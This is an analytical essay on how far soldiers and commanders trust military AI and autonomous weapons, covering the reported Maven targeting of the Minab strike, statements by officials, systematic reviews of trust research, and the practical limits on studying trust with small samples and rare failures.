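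The second case is the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which reportedly killed 168 people, including schoolchildren. According to Gupta's summary of what Reuters and the Washington Post had reported by 12 April 2026, American investigators believed that US forces were responsible, and the school was on a US target list. According to the same reporting, the military used Maven, a Palantir targeting system that ran partly on Anthropic's model Claude, to suggest targets, supply coordinates and rank the targets by importance.

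Nobody had established that Maven nominated the school as a target. A former senior defence official warned the Post against assuming that it had, because the site had probably been on American target lists for years. The Pentagon's preliminary review gave mistaken intelligence about the location as the probable cause, but investigators had not finished the full inquiry.

Minab is therefore not a confirmed case of people trusting an AI system too much. Gupta argues that people give AI outputs too much weight once they are part of the workflow, but an outdated paper list could have led to the same strike. Gupta also writes that the intelligence was out of date. If so, the people who approved the target trusted information that was no longer true. Faster software would make this problem worse if it left them less time to check how old each entry was.

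### What commanders and officials said in 2026

Senior officers have reassured the public about human control more often than they have described their own trust. According to Gupta, the head of US Central Command, which ran American operations against Iran, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. That statement describes the procedure but leaves open how long those humans have to decide, what they can see, and how often they refuse.

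In July, former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall said simulations and exercises would be key to building trust between operators and the new uncrewed aircraft (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). His advice fits the experience with Auto-GCAS, whose test pilots valued seeing the system in action. But exercises should also include failures, because if every simulated wingman behaves well, pilots will learn to trust a simulated aircraft that may be more reliable than the real one.

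Kendall was blunter the same week, when he compared machines with human operators and said, "Let the AI do it" (Stassis (2026), in *‘Let the AI do it’*). In September, Tucker (2026) reported in *Will airmen trust AI?* that leaders and operators would need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with AI agents. Comfort alone is a poor goal, since an airman can be comfortable with a system that is about to fail. Permissions may matter more, because an operator who has learned that a drone works well over open water can't use that knowledge if the rules are the same for every mission.

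Ramos would give machines much less freedom in close ground combat. He accepts that weapons which choose their own targets may work at high altitude or over the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. On a city street, however, a figure in a window may be hanging out laundry or preparing to fire, and a child crouching by the road may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. Ramos argues that soldiers use context and infer intent, while software only compares patterns, and that more data and computing power will not close the gap.

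His own mistake complicates his argument against letting a machine make the decision. He had experienced soldiers, air support and several sources that agreed, yet his judgement still led to two Rangers being wounded. The agreement gave him unwarranted confidence, much as several radars can share a false track. He acknowledges that AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions between his sources. His argument is strongest as a claim that machines have not yet shown they can make such decisions. The claim that they never could is harder to support from one firefight, and a commander can keep today's weapons out of a crowded street without accepting it.

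## What do systematic reviews say is missing?

Systematic reviews of trust in autonomous weapons mostly call for better ways to measure trust and clearer rules about who is responsible for a weapon's mistakes. Broader reviews add that researchers have questioned the public far more often than soldiers and have run most of their experiments in laboratories. These criticisms are largely fair, but some of what the reviews list as missing may already be known, because reviewers find only published work that matches their search terms.

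### How a systematic review works

Researchers doing a systematic review choose a question, search named databases for fixed terms and remove duplicates. They keep only the works that meet stated rules, such as a date range or a subject, and read those closely. Many follow PRISMA, a reporting standard under which they show how many works they dropped at each step. These steps make it harder to pick only convenient studies and let others repeat the search.

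Reviewers can combine the numbers from similar experiments. Ten small studies of how much one failure lowers soldiers' trust might together give a fairly precise answer. Reviewers can't combine arguments in the same way. If ten philosophers argue that soldiers will distrust a weapon that learns, a reviewer can tell that the view is common, but not whether soldiers actually distrust such weapons.

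### From 10,354 records to 45

*Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) is the most direct attempt to review research on trust in autonomous weapon systems. Cools and Maathuis searched five databases (IEEE Xplore, ACM, Taylor & Francis, SAGE Journals and Wiley) for work published between 2013 and 2023, using combinations of terms such as "AWS", "autonomous weapon systems", "trustworthy", "military" and "defence". The search returned 10,354 records, which they narrowed to 629 and then to 45.

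The abbreviation AWS may explain part of this large drop. It also stands for Amazon Web Services, so the search could match an article about trustworthy cloud computing for a defence ministry. The drop therefore may not mean that hardly anyone studies the subject.

The table of selected works lists 45 works in 46 rows, because a 2023 article by Brown appears twice. Cools and Maathuis class 26 of the rows as position papers, 10 as reviews, 7 as applications and 3 as surveys. More than half of the works therefore argue for a view, and only about ten would have collected new data even if every application and survey did.

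In this sample, people argue about trust in autonomous weapons much more often than they measure it. Useful research exists beyond those ten studies. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), from the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, describes research on trust in technology from fields as varied as cars, retail, health care and education. Much of it would never match a search for autonomous weapons. The interviews with F-16 pilots about their collision-avoidance system might not match either, because that system isn't a weapon. Hawley's work on Patriot appeared largely in reports from an Army laboratory and a think tank, and publishers' databases often leave out such reports.

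Cools and Maathuis group the challenges they found into five clusters, with bias, operational failures and accountability among the main concerns. They say in their abstract that they identify gaps in the understanding of trust during development and deployment. However, their research questions are about challenges and opportunities, and they do not sort their findings by phase. The review therefore doesn't show whether researchers know less about the engineers who design a drone or the soldiers who use it. This matters to anyone planning a study, because they would need access to a company to study the engineers and to a military unit to study the soldiers.

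### Two follow-ups from the same search

Maathuis and Cools published two further papers in 2025. One, *Risks and Control Measures for Building Trustworthy Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides the risks into technical ones, such as misidentified targets and cyberattacks, and "socio-technical" ones, such as misplaced trust and unclear responsibility. It then describes eight groups of control measures, from testing to regulation, and lists two research priorities: techniques for calibrating trust between people and AI, and ways to trace decisions from a weapon's design to its deployment.

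The other paper, Maathuis and Cools's *Risks and Control Measures for Assuring the Safety of Trustworthy Autonomous Weapon*, concentrates on safety and describes more specific controls. These include a route planner that steers vessels around areas where an enemy is jamming satellite navigation, software that switches a drone to a secure mode when it detects an attack on its computer, and machines that destroy themselves if they lose contact. An enemy with a jammer could exploit the self-destruct control to wipe out a whole swarm. The paper's lists would help an engineer check for omissions, but they don't rank the controls by how well they work.

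Both papers report the same 10,354 records as the 2024 review, but they describe the search differently. They give the date range as 2023 alone, although their findings draw on work from as early as 2013. The safety paper lists only four databases and omits Taylor & Francis, yet it reports the same total and cites articles from that publisher's journals. The researchers most likely reused their original search and misprinted the details. The risks they list may still be real, but nobody could repeat the search from these descriptions, and repeatability is a large part of what makes a review systematic. Counting the three papers as three independent findings would also be a mistake.

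Some of the claims rest on evidence about subjects other than autonomous weapons. Maathuis and Cools cite an experiment on promises and trust repair in automation generally to support the claim that unreliable weapons erode operators' confidence. In their safety paper, they cite an article on the ethics of drones in journalism to support a warning that operators could become desensitised. They also cite Roff and Danks for the idea that trust grows when a weapon behaves as its operators expect. This is plausible, but Roff and Danks argued for it without testing it on soldiers.

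### Reviews that looked elsewhere

Pekarev, Värno and Talves reviewed 42 peer-reviewed articles on military autonomous technologies, not only weapons. They connect users' trust to a system's reliability, its transparency and the experience of using it. They argue that trust is a "fundamental determinant" of how well such systems work in stressful conditions, and they call for better measurement and for accountability frameworks.

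That last claim needs more evidence than a correlation between trust and success. If the crews with the best-maintained drones trust them most and also complete the most missions, good maintenance could explain both. To show that trust itself made the difference, researchers would have to change how much crews trusted identical drones and then compare the results. In some cases more trust would make the results worse, as it did for the Patriot crews.

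Konaev and colleagues summarised the research on trust, though not in a systematic review. They also counted mentions of the word in the US military's public research budgets for fiscal year 2020 and found few. They caution that many descriptions used related words, such as "reliability" and "explainability", so the count probably understates how much relevant work the military was paying for. Public budgets also don't show what classified programmes were studying.

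Their list of seven research needs is more useful than the count. The first two are research under operational conditions and research with allied countries. The other five are to find out which kinds of transparency help, whether explanations matter if a machine is reliable, how trust changes with workload, how a machine should communicate uncertainty, and how reliable it must be before people can trust it.

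Several of these needs come from conflicting experimental results. In one series of experiments, people worked with a simulated robotic mule that carried loads for an infantry squad. They understood it best when it displayed its intentions, its reasons and the likely outcome, but also displaying its uncertainty did not increase their trust further. In other studies, people trusted machines more when the machines reported their uncertainty. Trust fell when the mule made mistakes, and a more transparent display did not reduce the drop.

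Konaev and colleagues also describe a flight-simulator experiment with 25 pilots. A false alarm indicated an engine fire while the other instruments showed nothing wrong, and all 25 shut the engine down. By the usual statistical standard, at least about 89% of similar pilots would do the same in that simulator. But an army couldn't use this figure to predict how many air-defence crews would fire at a false track after a month of false alarms.

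*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) describes an earlier review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems. That review found that most of the studies also took place in laboratories and had limited relevance to real conditions.

Research on actual wars is scarcer still. *The Use of AI and Robotics in Armed Conflicts*, a 2024 review by Meslin, ten Thij and colleagues, covers the ethics and law of autonomous weapons. They found 162 articles and could obtain 114 through their libraries. Of the 44 from 2022 to 2024, only 8 mentioned the war in Ukraine and 7 the war in Gaza. Even these counts may overstate the research on those wars, because an article can mention a war without containing evidence from it.

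Meslin and colleagues also found that researchers had changed what they counted as a lethal autonomous weapon. Before 2022, articles commonly said that no such weapons existed yet. Later articles included loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find a target, and dated their use to 2016 or earlier. A reviewer using the older definition would therefore find no combat evidence on lethal autonomous weapons.

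### Which gaps recur

In *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, a policy review published by King's College London, Krause (2021) adds that most studies ask the public and that military users remain "considerably under-researched". The table lists this and the other gaps alongside the closest evidence published since 2023.

| Gap | Who raises it | Closest newer evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Studies that follow the same people over time | Maathuis and Cools say trust evolves with use, but do not make such studies a priority | Eleven US soldiers answered questions at four stages of training; no scores published |
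| Measures fitted to weapons | Pekarev and colleagues and Konaev and colleagues want better or more consistent measures of trust generally | A US Army questionnaire about armed robots, which may not measure trust clearly |
| Commanders as subjects | Krause, for military users in general | Surveys of senior US officers; Israeli experiments on approving strikes |
| Evidence from combat | Konaev and colleagues ask for operational conditions; Meslin and colleagues count few mentions of recent wars | Reports of wide use in Ukraine, without data on crews' trust |
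| Accountability | Cools and Maathuis, Maathuis and Cools, Pekarev and colleagues | A draft US law that would require a record of failures and near misses |

Accountability and measurement are the gaps that recur most clearly across the reviews. The case for the other three comes more from reading the reviews together than from any reviewer's explicit request.

Reviewers who ask for accountability want different things. Maathuis and Cools want decisions to be traceable. If a drone attacked a tractor, good records might show that training pictures had been mislabelled, that an engineer had released the software without testing it on farmland, and that a commander had drawn the search area around a village. A court or military inquiry would still have to decide who should answer for the attack.

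Many writers fear a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does. In a survey of 1,006 Americans that Meslin and colleagues describe, people put more blame for civilian deaths on the machine, its manufacturer and its software developer as the weapon became more autonomous. They did not blame the operator or the commander any less, and they blamed humans most at every level of autonomy. So the public doesn't seem inclined to excuse people because a machine chose the target, though convicting someone would be much harder than blaming them in a survey.

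### What newer work has narrowed

Researchers have made the most progress in finding military people to study. In 2021 Krause cited one exception to the shortage of such studies, Galliott and Wyatt's survey of Australian officer cadets, who rated how much 13 features of autonomous systems mattered to them. Safety and accurate targeting mattered a great deal to the cadets, but lower operating costs, which officials often advertise, did not. In 2024 Lushenko still complained that scholars had mostly studied the public's trust in AI, for example in driverless vehicles and police surveillance.

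His own survey of senior American officers helped fill the gap, and the Israeli experiments went further by having military personnel use a replica of a real targeting tool. But neither study followed a commander who had approved a real weapon and then had to live with the results. Balis and O'Neill assume that operators, commanders, political leaders and the public must all trust military AI before armed forces can adopt it effectively. Political leaders are still almost absent from the research these reviews cover.

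Measurement has improved less. Kahn and colleagues compared the trust of West Point cadets and civilians by asking both groups how far they agreed with statements about AI, for example that it is exciting, that organisations use it unethically, and that they would like to use it in daily life. These questions suit a study of general attitudes, but a soldier could find AI exciting and still refuse to walk in front of an armed robot. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) points out that existing questionnaires, which were designed to measure trust in people or in automation, may miss what is distinctive about teams of humans and autonomous agents.

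Mezzacappa and colleagues came closer to what armies need by writing questions about covering fire and friendly fire, but their difficulties with the questionnaire show that military topics alone do not make a good measure. The Pentagon's 2025 testing guidebook describes how to gather evidence of trustworthiness. Researchers also need that evidence to judge whether soldiers' trust is warranted.

Few studies track trust over time, which leaves some basic questions open. Konaev and colleagues cite a global survey of 18,000 adults in which younger people trusted AI more than older people. The difference may be generational, in which case distrust should fade from armies as today's young soldiers are promoted. Or people may become warier with age, and commanders will go on trusting AI less than the soldiers they lead. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to survey the same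 people again years later.

### Why the rest are hard to close

Secrecy limits what reviewers can find. If an army learns that its crews believe every alarm in heavy rain, it has good reason to keep that secret, because an enemy who knew would send decoys in the rain. Reviewers therefore can't tell whether a problem is unstudied or the findings are classified. Published reports may also overstate success. If ten units try a drone and only the four with the best results may write about it, even a perfect review of the published reports will overestimate the drone's performance.

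Armies could safely publish some of this research, such as their questionnaires and descriptions of how trust changed during training, while keeping the weapon's failure rates secret. They could also share the full results with allies. Konaev and colleagues want joint research with allies partly because commanders from one country might refuse to use a system that another country's troops depend on.

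Samples are small partly because larger ones are expensive. Suppose 60% of soldiers stop a wrong attack after the usual course, and researchers want to know whether a new course raises this to 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, they need about 150 soldiers on each course. But armies train soldiers in platoons, and members of a platoon share instructors and habits. With 30 soldiers in each platoon and even a weak correlation of 0.05 between their results, the researchers would need about two and a half times as many soldiers, or roughly 25 platoons in all.

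Following those soldiers for two years is even harder. If a quarter of them leave each year, only 56% will remain at the end, so researchers would have to start with about 44 platoons. By comparison, the US Army's study had 114 soldiers across six events. Researchers would have even fewer commanders to study, because an army has thousands of riflemen but few people who approve the use of a new weapon.

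More funding would do little to make rare failures easier to study. Suppose a drone makes a wrongful attack once in 1,000 launches on average, and researchers follow its crews for 500 launches. They have only a 39% chance of seeing a wrongful attack. To study how trust changes after 20 such attacks, they should expect to wait for about 20,000 launches, and somebody would have to discover every mistake. They can stage failures in a simulator, but the crew knows that nobody has died.

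Researchers could partly solve this problem by studying near misses. If crews stop ten wrong attacks for every one that goes ahead, the same 20,000 launches would produce about 200 near misses. Researchers could ask each crew what it noticed, how much it trusted the drone beforehand and whether it flew the next mission differently. Armies would have to record near misses and let researchers see the records.
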